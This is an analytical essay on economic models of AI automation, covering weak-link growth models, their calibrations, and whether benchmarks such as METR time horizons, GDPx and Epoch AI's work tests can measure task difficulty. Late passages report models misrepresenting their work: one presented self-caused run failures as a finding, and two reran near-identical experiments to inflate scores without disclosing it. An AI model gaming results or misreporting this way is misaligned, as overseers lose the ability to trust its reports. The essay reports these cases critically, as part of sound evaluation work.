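For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, the paper reports a gain of 18%, although its formula gives 19%. Either gain is small for infinite productivity on a third of the economy. Spread over a decade, though, that gain would add nearly two percentage points a year to growth, almost doubling the usual US rate.

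The calculation also leaves displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the other human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula for combining tasks would give a gain of about 48%. The small number therefore depends partly on σ and partly on displaced workers staying idle.

### Two simulations with three endings

In the full model, a fixed share of output funds research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks in both research and production, which raises output and funds more research. Ideas raise productivity across all tasks together, so nobody can aim research at the bottlenecks.

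Jones and Tonetti run the model with two speeds of machine improvement. In the first, machines keep improving at the rate recorded in the private business sector. In the second, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in computer and electronics manufacturing. For each speed, $\bar f$ determines which of three outcomes follows: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

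| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6% a year | 9.5% a year |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income per person compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Ending: machines do every task | Growth explodes, but not this century | Infinite income before 2060 |
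| Ending: people's share shrinks towards zero | Growth climbs slowly towards 19% | Infinite income before 2060 |
| Ending: people keep 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

The computing column starts at twice the historical growth rate, so it describes an economy in which growth had already sped up by 2020. Its dates make more sense as years since such a speedup than as calendar forecasts.

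In the business column, the three endings give almost the same path for 75 years. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026) summarizes a February seminar by Jones and Tonetti on an earlier version of their paper. They estimated that income would become infinite in about two centuries if machines end up doing everything. They also presented the delay as time to deal with inequality and the risks of AI.

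The endings look alike because $\bar f$ is so small. For people to keep 3% of tasks, it has to be about minus one millionth. In 2023, $f$ was about 0.0015 at the task that machines were just taking over, some 1,400 times larger in magnitude. A shift of one millionth is too small to detect there, but it determines the outcome once $f$ has fallen to a few millionths.

At the average pace since 1950, machine advantage would grow another hundredfold in 76 years. Machines would then do 94.0% of tasks if people are going to keep 3% forever, 94.1% in the intermediate case, and 94.2% if machines will eventually do everything (assuming an equal shift in the opposite direction). No survey of tasks could detect that difference. Seventy years of history are equally consistent with eventual infinite income and with eventual growth of half a percent a year, and Jones and Tonetti do not try to choose between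 them.

### How close the model is to exploding

In the intermediate case, growth explodes only if the feedback from output to research and back is strong enough. Jones and Tonetti measure this with an index of returns, written here as R:

$$R=\frac{1}{3}\left(\theta_\ell+\frac{s_K^*}{1-s_K^*}\,\theta_k\right)$$

A 1% increase in ideas makes people θ_ℓ percent more productive at their tasks and machines θ_k percent more productive at theirs. The factor of one third reflects how much harder ideas become to find, since in the long run 3% more output yields only 1% more ideas. Each extra 1% of output therefore eventually raises output per person by another R percent. If R is below 1, the feedback weakens with each round and growth in output per person settles at Rn/(1 − R), where n is population growth. If R is above 1, the feedback strengthens and growth explodes.

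| Calibration | μ | Capital's long-run share | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, March, labels corrected | 3.93 | 36% | 0.95 | Growth of 19% a year in the long run |
| Business, March, labels as printed | 3.46 | 41% | 1.13 | Explosion |
| Business, January, σ = 0.5 | 5.43 | 37% | 1.40 | Explosion |
| Computing, March, labels corrected | 3.93 | 36% | 2.06 | Explosion |

Swapping two similar numbers moves the business calibration across the R = 1 threshold, and a much smaller change would too. With the other inputs fixed, R passes 1 when μ falls below about 3.79, or equivalently when capital's long-run share rises above about 38%. The share was 42% in 2023. With the same σ, the model implies an explosion if the recent rise in that share is permanent, but not if it is temporary.

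Whether income eventually becomes infinite matters less for this century than it sounds. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the time until it does, 1/((R − 1)g), where g is the initial growth rate. With R at 1.13 and growth at 2%, that is about 370 years. Their slides give 178 years for the January calibration. The formula is only approximate (for computing it gives 23 years, while the simulation takes about 40), but it explains how a calibration in which income becomes infinite and one in which it doesn't can look the same for several generations.

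The 19% figure shouldn't carry much weight either, because it assumes that the population grows 1% a year forever. At 0.2% a year the same formula gives 3.8%, and with a constant population, economic growth eventually stops. The figure also depends on how close R is to 1. With population growth at 1%, lowering R from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts it from 19% to 9%.

### Changing σ and the automation rate

Jones and Tonetti test the historical results against different values of σ and against the possibility that ChatGPT reported twice the true automation rate. For the private business sector:

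| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most that baseline growth could be, per year | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Least that machines' lead could be, per year | 2.2% | 3.6% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Least TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not reported |

A loss of more than 100% means that productivity would have fallen. The finding that machines improved much faster than people holds for every σ in the table, but not if the automation rate is halved. The lower limit on the machines' lead then drops to only 0.1% a year, and in the software industry it is negative. Because these are lower limits, the true lead could still be large, but the data would no longer show it.

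An error of that size is easy to imagine. If machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and the true automation rate was half the measured one, they did about 64% in 2023 instead of 81%. An overstatement of 17 percentage points in one language model's estimate of the 2023 share would therefore be enough to remove the paper's main historical result for the economy as a whole.

The simulations are sensitive to the same two inputs. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for the returns index in terms of the data:

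$$R\approx\frac{0.5\%+\dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{3\%}$$

The 0.5% is their guess at how fast people improve, and the 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. With x = 1.7%, R is about 0.8 at σ = 0.1 and 1.3 at σ = 0.5. Halving the automation rate at σ = 0.3 gives an R of roughly 0.57, which implies long-run growth of about 1.3% a year, slower than today.

The evidence on σ is indirect. Jones and Tonetti start from estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates should exceed σ, the elasticity between individual tasks, because firms can also respond to costs by automating more tasks. They also point to the income that computers earn for their owners, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of private business income in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power became vastly more abundant. Computers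 were taking over new tasks throughout, which should have raised their share. The fall is therefore decent evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't show how far below.

The authors lowered σ from 0.5 in January to 0.3 in March. By the summer it was 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor, and the November version probably uses 0.2 too. In *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, written the day after that version's release, Neely (2026) quoted two of the authors' results for tasks worth 1% of GDP. Making those tasks ten times more productive raises output by less than 1%, while making them ten times less productive immediately cuts output by 68%. The CES formula gives a 68% loss at σ = 0.2, but only 39% at σ = 0.3.

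The medium-term forecast changed little across these revisions. Income per person in 2060 was 19% above the old trend in the January version, 13% above it in the March version, and 15% above it in Jones's slides from May. The versions differ on whether growth ever explodes, but in all of them, if automation continues at its historical pace, someone starting work today would barely notice the acceleration before retiring.

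### Would AI follow the same curve?

Bayesian Investor argues against extending the historical trend because, about a decade ago, AI shifted from systems built for one task to systems whose learning carries over between tasks. The industry data behind the paper end between 2017 and 2023, too early for such a change to show up. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by around 2030, and thinks energy and other physical limits will then hold back growth more than human labour does.

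Bayesian Investor also attributes the paper's slow growth almost entirely to its low σ rather than to its automation rate. The approximation for R doesn't support that, because only x/(1 − σ) matters there. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore has the same effect as raising the automation rate by 60%. The automation rate's importance strengthens the objection, since AI might change that rate.

The computing calibration partly addresses this by covering the possibility that AI speeds up the frontier. It makes machines improve more than twice as fast, and growth approaches 10% by 2040. Growth reaches 13% in the re-run simulations in Jones's May slides, where the calibration is labelled "Moore's Law Everywhere". But μ is unchanged, so the hardest tasks remain as far behind the others as before. If AI is unusually general, it should close some of that distance, which in this model means a lower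 μ and a thinner tail. Once μ falls below 1/(1 − σ), or about 1.4 at σ = 0.3, labour's share of income goes to zero even though people always keep some tasks. Neither calibration explores values of μ that low.

The two sides also disagree about particular tasks. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still be doing some of them decades from now, such as sitting up with a confused dementia patient, rewiring a building under renovation, teaching kindergarten, closing a difficult deal and playing professional sport.

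Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. Professional sport is probably supplementary work in Restrepo's sense, meaning that growth doesn't depend on it, so the prediction may not cover it.

Jones's own view lies between his two calibrations. His essay on AI and the economic future appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. In it, translated into Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), he describes one future in which AI sharply accelerates growth over the next 25 to 30 years and another in which it merely continues the usual 2%. He considers both possible and expects something in the middle, with growth perhaps exceeding 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. (Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026. The company approached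 him after the essay had reached proofs.)

The steady 2% growth rate is ambiguous evidence. Jones points out that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived without raising American growth above its usual rate, and that growth might have slowed without them. If so, AI could be the latest in a series of inventions needed just to keep growth at that rate. His example of a long tail is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after vehicles competed in a 2005 race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. This example fits the weak-link account well, though most of those years came before the kind of general-purpose AI that Bayesian Investor has in mind.

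Jones adds that weak links may bring forward the harms of AI even as they delay its benefits, because breaking one essential link can do great damage. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at programming to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Neely's two numbers show the same asymmetry.

Evidence on the frontier's speed should arrive much sooner than evidence on the tail. By 2030, growth is still close to 2% in the business calibration but above 6% in the computing one, a gap that would be visible in ordinary national accounts. But even in the computing calibration, fast growth in 2030 wouldn't be evidence of whether people will keep the last 3% of tasks.

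## Can the difficulty of tasks be measured?

Jones and Tonetti estimated the hard tail without testing machines on hard tasks, but other researchers test machines on tasks directly. To estimate the difficulty distribution Φ from such tests, a modeller would need a random sample of all the work in the economy, the wage bill for each task in the sample, and the lowest AI capability at which a machine can do each task. That capability would have to be measured on the same scale as the frontier, and in most of the models that scale is effective compute.

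No existing study comes close to measuring how difficult tasks are. Test designers choose tasks that they can specify and grade, run whichever models are available, and record how often each model succeeds. Success rates show which models are better and which tasks are harder, but not by how much.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals like those of the Celsius scale, where one degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature. This is less of a problem for estimating dates of automation than it may seem, because the pace of automation depends on the hazard rate multiplied by the frontier's speed. Stretching part of the scale so that one unit becomes two halves the hazard rate per unit there and doubles the speed, so the dates stay the same.

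The objection does affect claims about a distribution's shape. A distribution that is uniform in the logarithm of compute need not be uniform in another unit, so calling a distribution "uniform" or "exponential" is meaningful only if the scale is specified. The objection also affects extrapolation, since a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another.

### Task length as a stand-in for difficulty

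The most widely quoted unit of task difficulty is human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In terms of the logarithm of task length, the curve can be written as

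$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{k}}$$

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon, and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. Between 2019 and 2024 the horizon of the best model doubled about every seven months, and since 2023 it has doubled about every four months.

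This growth has left the test with few tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

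METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

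The level of the estimated time horizons depends quite heavily on the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%.

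For a model of automation, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the level is tolerable, because it amounts to 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This could bias the doubling time as well as the level. Testing this would take data that METR hasn't published.

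Fithian's (2026) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* poses a more awkward problem for a difficulty scale. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose in close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

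If a large share of the economy's work consisted of tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes, and those tasks behaved like METR's software tasks, machines would have become able to do most of them at about the same time, and the density φ would have a peak at the corresponding difficulty. Nobody has counted the economy's tasks by length, though, so METR's results can show which lengths are hard but not how much work each length contains.

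### Half the time is not automation

A firm that hands a task to a machine usually needs the machine to succeed much more than half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% ones, because those would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. The formula above shows roughly how far apart these horizons are. Suppose the 50% horizon is a 40-hour working week. The values of k here are illustrative; at k = 1, the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length.

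| Required success rate | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| 90% | 4.4 hours | 13 hours |
| 99% | 24 minutes | 4 hours |

METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success and expects the same at higher levels. In that case, requiring greater reliability delays automation by a fixed amount and does not create a long tail. With achievable task length doubling every four months, machines would reach 99% success on a task of given length 27 months after reaching 50% if k is 1, and 13 months after if k is 2. The calculation assumes that the logistic curve holds far from the middle, where METR has the fewest results to check it.

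Reliability requirements can produce a long tail of task difficulty if tasks differ enough in how much error they allow. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* reports experiments that varied the amount of training data, the number of training steps and the size of computer vision models. All three had diminishing returns, so moving from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy.

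To see what this could imply for Φ, suppose the error rate falls as a power of compute, so that after x orders of magnitude it is $10^{-ax}$. A task that tolerates an error rate of ε then becomes feasible at

$$x=\frac{1}{a}\log_{10}\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If tolerances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the share of tasks still out of reach is also $10^{-ax}$. Task difficulty then follows an exponential distribution, which produces the constant-fraction rule of Aghion and colleagues. With a = 0.25, for example, machines can do 90% of tasks after four orders of magnitude and 99% after eight.

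The far end of this distribution would depend entirely on how many tasks tolerate almost no error. If no task required an error rate below one in 10,000, the distribution would stop at 16 orders of magnitude. There is some reason to expect a stopping point, because the people who do these tasks today make mistakes, though organisations often achieve a lower error rate than one person would by having others check the work.

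Researchers could collect the data needed to measure task difficulty. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* draws on a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts, who said how accurate a system would have to be at particular tasks. The study covers only 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, which leaves out work such as judging a legal argument or calming a client. It also finds that a single firm would profitably automate work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay for those visual tasks, mostly by automating part of a task and leaving the rest to a person. A model that treats each task as either automated or not cannot represent this partial automation.

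### Tasks of the same length can differ enormously

Length explains only part of why tasks are hard for machines. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length were a precise measure of difficulty, nearly all those tasks would have had mixed results.

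The differences between kinds of work are larger still. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that when models have to operate a computer by looking at the screen, their horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline numbers. If the factor is 100, a five-hour horizon becomes three minutes. Both horizons had been growing at about the same rate, so computer use lags by several years at most. Models have since improved on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for the new model, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and the new model took about half as long per task. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

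Even within one company, AI agents' success rates vary widely from task to task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well coding agents did on work that the company's researchers gave them. Agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

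In METR's formula with k = 1, the difference between success rates of 79% and 25% is equivalent to making the task 11 times longer. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and people tend to delegate what they think will work, so the success rate on all of their tasks is probably lower.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Because Naam had no METR measurements for these models, he estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure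 and 177 times Google's. The internal figures would therefore be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Some of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam also takes up. Some real requests rest on a mistaken idea or lack essential information. If 15% of the requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With k = 1, that alone would make the measured horizon four times shorter. A gap of about a factor of eight would remain, and it's hard to attribute all of that to the conversion from one index to another.

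METR's description of its tasks explains much of the rest. The tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can be graded automatically. The people who set the human times had no background in the project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, and someone familiar with the code might need much less. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people graded the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

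The way developers train models probably widens this gap. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for success, works best where a computer can check the answer. It has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, drawing on *MIT Technology Review*). METR's latest update included some such tasks. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

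This is a problem for measurement and for the idea of a single frontier. If developers can make checkable tasks easy years before others of the same length, a task's difficulty depends on what they decide to train for. The ranking of tasks by difficulty could then change, and Φ would no longer be a fixed function of compute. A modeller could use a separate distribution for each kind of work, but this would add many more parameters that nobody has measured.

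### Do tasks become automatable together or in bursts?

Workers in every occupation see gradual change if machines get better at nearly everything at once, but they see no change for years and then a great deal if machines suddenly master one group of tasks after another. The slope of METR's curve, k, is evidence about which pattern to expect. For tasks of a given length, going from 10% success to 90% requires the horizon to grow 81-fold if k is 1 and 9-fold if k is 2. If the horizon doubles every four months, that takes about 25 months or 13 months, respectively, so success on a group of tasks of similar length rises over a year or two.

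GPT-5 either always or never solved two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, so a smooth average conceals many sudden switches on individual tasks. The pattern seems different for longer tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 19 software tasks that take a person more than eight hours, and solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Its results on the other ten, about half of the total, varied between attempts. A firm could already use such a system by running it several times if it can check the results cheaply, but otherwise it would have to wait.

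A burst can also come from the standard a piece of work has to meet. Suppose a report has to satisfy 20 requirements, and a machine meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Share of reports that meet all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Most of the improvement in the first column produces no reports that a firm could use without corrections. The last few points then make most of the reports acceptable. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in the same reports, which would make the change more gradual. Still, steady progress on the requirements would look like a burst to an observer who tracked only finished work.

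In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task was sensible, but a test that excludes tasks machines already do well measures their performance only on the tasks still left to people, so the average score can stay low while the automation share rises.

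### Tests on professional work

Epoch AI's test is an attempt to avoid clean, automatically graded tasks. It began in February 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three parts of his job to AI tools. Claude Code built a working copy of the web interface for the GATE model, but its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas, an AI web browser, copied an article into the newsletter software and then made up the footnotes.

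Ho's forecasts for the three tasks have little to do with how long the tasks take a person. Building the interface would take several days, and he thought AI would have an even chance of doing it by late 2027. Publishing the article would take about two hours, but he thought AI would not have an even chance of doing it until mid-2028. He expected AI to write a good article last, around the start of 2029, although he finds writing one much easier than building the interface. This is another example of Moravec's paradox, and it suggests that a worker's own sense of what is hard is a poor guide to the ranking in Φ.

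Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the test had grown to 11 tasks and six models by October. The tasks range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and staff grade the results by the standards they apply to one another. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Most of the experiment may have been competent, but its conclusion would have misled a reader who trusted it.

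In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. That 17-point gap is a good reason to doubt that one number can describe the frontier. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

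Larger tests of professional work give very different results. OpenAI's GDPval covers a wide range of occupations in the US economy, and hundreds of experts helped to write its tasks. When Ho wrote about it in February, GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on the test, with no comparable effect on the economy. On GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November, the best model scores 19.3%. GDPx's 206 tasks come from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

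Both results can be correct because OpenAI and SemiAnalysis chose different tasks. OpenAI aimed to represent the economy, while SemiAnalysis picked the fields where it expects the best models to be most valuable, left out others such as government and real estate, and wanted a test that current models would mostly fail. Neither score estimates the automation share, but together they are decent evidence that professional tasks vary widely in difficulty, since models could match experts on one large set months before they could do a fifth of the other.

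The GDPx scores also reflect a kind of difficulty unrelated to capability. Safety filters stop some models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, which lowers their overall scores. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking without those three fields. More compute won't automate tasks that a developer forbids its model to do, just as it won't automate tasks that the law reserves for people.

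The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. A reader's comment under the post by Hong and colleagues quotes early results, in which the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Those models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to what AI can do now. About 46% of the failures were finished work of unprofessional quality, and another 36% had incomplete or unusable files. A project fails if any essential part of it fails, so AI could score low even if it can do most of the steps.

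### Large tasks made of small steps

The same problem affects the occupational lists that economists use in place of Φ. A single task in O*NET, the US database of occupations, often combines several activities. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* counts 73,308 smaller activities within its 18,796 tasks, or nearly four per task. The researchers had to use a language model, GPT-4o, to count the visual steps in each task, and had to check its answers by hand.

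Suppose every task has four steps, and a machine has to manage all of them. If machines can do 90% of steps, and the hard steps are scattered at random, they can do only 66% of whole tasks. Far out in the tail, the share of tasks still out of reach is about four times the share of steps. Under an exponential distribution in which the remaining share halves every five orders of magnitude, that factor of four means a delay of ten orders of magnitude. Bundling steps into tasks doesn't change the tail's hazard rate, but it can greatly delay every milestone. The delay is much shorter if the hard steps are concentrated in a few tasks.

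Firms can also unbundle a task, giving the three easy steps to a machine and keeping the fourth. Korinek and Suh rely on this when they divide work into very small pieces. But METR defines a long task as one that people can't split into independent parts, such as debugging a complex system in which every repair reveals another fault. In METR's results, agents do worse on these tasks even when each step is simple, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in connecting the steps. A list of small pieces would therefore have to include keeping track of the whole as a separate task, perhaps one of the hardest.

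Ho describes something similar in his job. If an AI wrote better podcast questions than he and his colleagues do, the scarce skill would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks people usually discover such bottlenecks only when they reach them. If he is right, a list of tasks written in advance is likely to leave out some of the hardest ones.

### What the tests can show about the shape

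Converting task length into effective compute gives a rough width for the middle of the distribution. Going from one minute to a 40-hour week takes about 11 doublings, or just under four years at one doubling every four months. If effective compute grows by half to one order of magnitude a year, software tasks in that range span two to four orders of magnitude of effective compute. The 40- to 100-fold gap for computer use would add another one or two.

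The total, about three to six orders of magnitude, is close to the FLOP gaps of four and 5.9 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Epoch AI assumed. This mildly supports both models, although the calculation covers only work on a computer, uses a 50% success threshold, and attributes all progress to effective compute. It is also strong evidence against nearly all tasks lying within a single order of magnitude, which would make automation extremely sudden.

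Within that range, the evidence favours a broad, smooth spread but can't distinguish a straight line from a bell curve. Steady growth in the horizon fits a straight line, but a bell curve somewhat better fits Fithian's flat stretch and the number of partly independent factors that seem to make a task hard (its length, its messiness, the accuracy it demands). An exponential distribution is also possible, since it would differ from the others mainly at the hard end.

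The last column shows how much we could learn about that end from each test. It gives the largest share of the economy's tasks that could still be out of a future model's reach, at 95% confidence, if the model passed every task in the test and those tasks were a random sample of the economy.

| Test | Tasks | Result so far | Share that a perfect score could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | 228 | Horizon of at least 16 hours | 1.3% |
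| METR, tasks of 16 hours or more | 5 | Too few to measure | 45% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 2.5% of projects in early results | 1.2% |
| GDPx | 206 | 19.3% | 1.4% |
| Epoch AI's own work, October | 11 | 65% of requirements | 24% |

Even a perfect score on a perfectly drawn sample of this size couldn't distinguish an economy in which machines do 99% of tasks from one in which they do all of them. If the last tasks are essential, output has a ceiling in the first economy but not in the second. Larger samples would help, but they are expensive for the tasks that matter here. Timing people on a year-long task takes at least a year of somebody's work, and METR needs several people per task to get a reliable average.

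The samples are also far from random. Designers leave out tasks that they can't describe exactly, that depend on years of shared context, or whose success becomes clear only much later. When tests do include such tasks, they are among those on which models do worst, so they are probably more common in the hard tail of the distribution than in the middle.

All these tests also take place on a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest models almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and notes that this excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people. It also excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Bouquet and Sheffi attribute 34% of US wages to tasks that language models can't speed up, most of them manual. Even passing every test in the table wouldn't show whether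 those tasks lie one order of magnitude beyond the frontier or ten.

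## Can the hardest tasks be automated sooner, or avoided?

Even a perfect measurement of the hard tail could go out of date, because researchers choose which tasks to work on and firms can reorganise production so that a task disappears. Most of the models so far instead fix the difficulty of every task and let the frontier move through the list. In the tail, the output ceiling rises at hg/(1 − σ) a year. That pace can change only if the hazard rate h, the frontier's speed g, the list of remaining tasks, or people's productivity at those tasks changes.

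### The reward for automating a bottleneck

In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas raise productivity on all tasks together. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that firms would have intense incentives to aim research at the bottlenecks. That would raise the hazard rate for the hardest tasks and speed up growth. Coey does not model this, and admits that proposing extensions is vastly easier than building them.

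Jones and Tonetti's numbers show how large the incentive is. In 1950, people did 67% of tasks and earned 65% of income, so a task left to people was worth about as much as the average task. By 2023, they did 19% of tasks and earned 58% of income, so each remaining task was worth about three times the average. If labour's share stayed at 58% until machines did 99% of tasks, each remaining task would be worth 58 times the average.

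If the hazard rate rose in proportion to that reward, machines would take over a constant number of tasks each year instead of a constant fraction of those remaining. At the present rate of 0.32% of all tasks a year, they would take over all the remaining tasks in 59 years, with no long tail.

History gives little support to the idea that a larger reward speeds up automation. The reward tripled between 1950 and 2023, yet the measured automation rate stayed between 1.6% and 1.9% a year. Perhaps the remaining tasks became harder just fast enough to cancel out the stronger incentive. If so, the historical rate already includes the effect of directed research, and a modeller who added that effect separately would count it twice.

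### AI that does AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, the frontier's speed g rises and every task in the tail can be automated sooner. How much g can rise depends on whether AI can do the hard parts of research.

AI models did poorly in the most direct test so far. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment in which two models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower, and at similar running times the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get better scores by chance, and neither made this clear in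 its report.

Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, still didn't match it, so the idea was hard to carry out as well as to think of. The test covered only one technique, though, and Owen and Bye expect to repeat it with others.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results on a broader set of 45 research tasks. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that builds it. Each task is scored by how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect result an agent closes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%, about five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which came out roughly a month earlier. On pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

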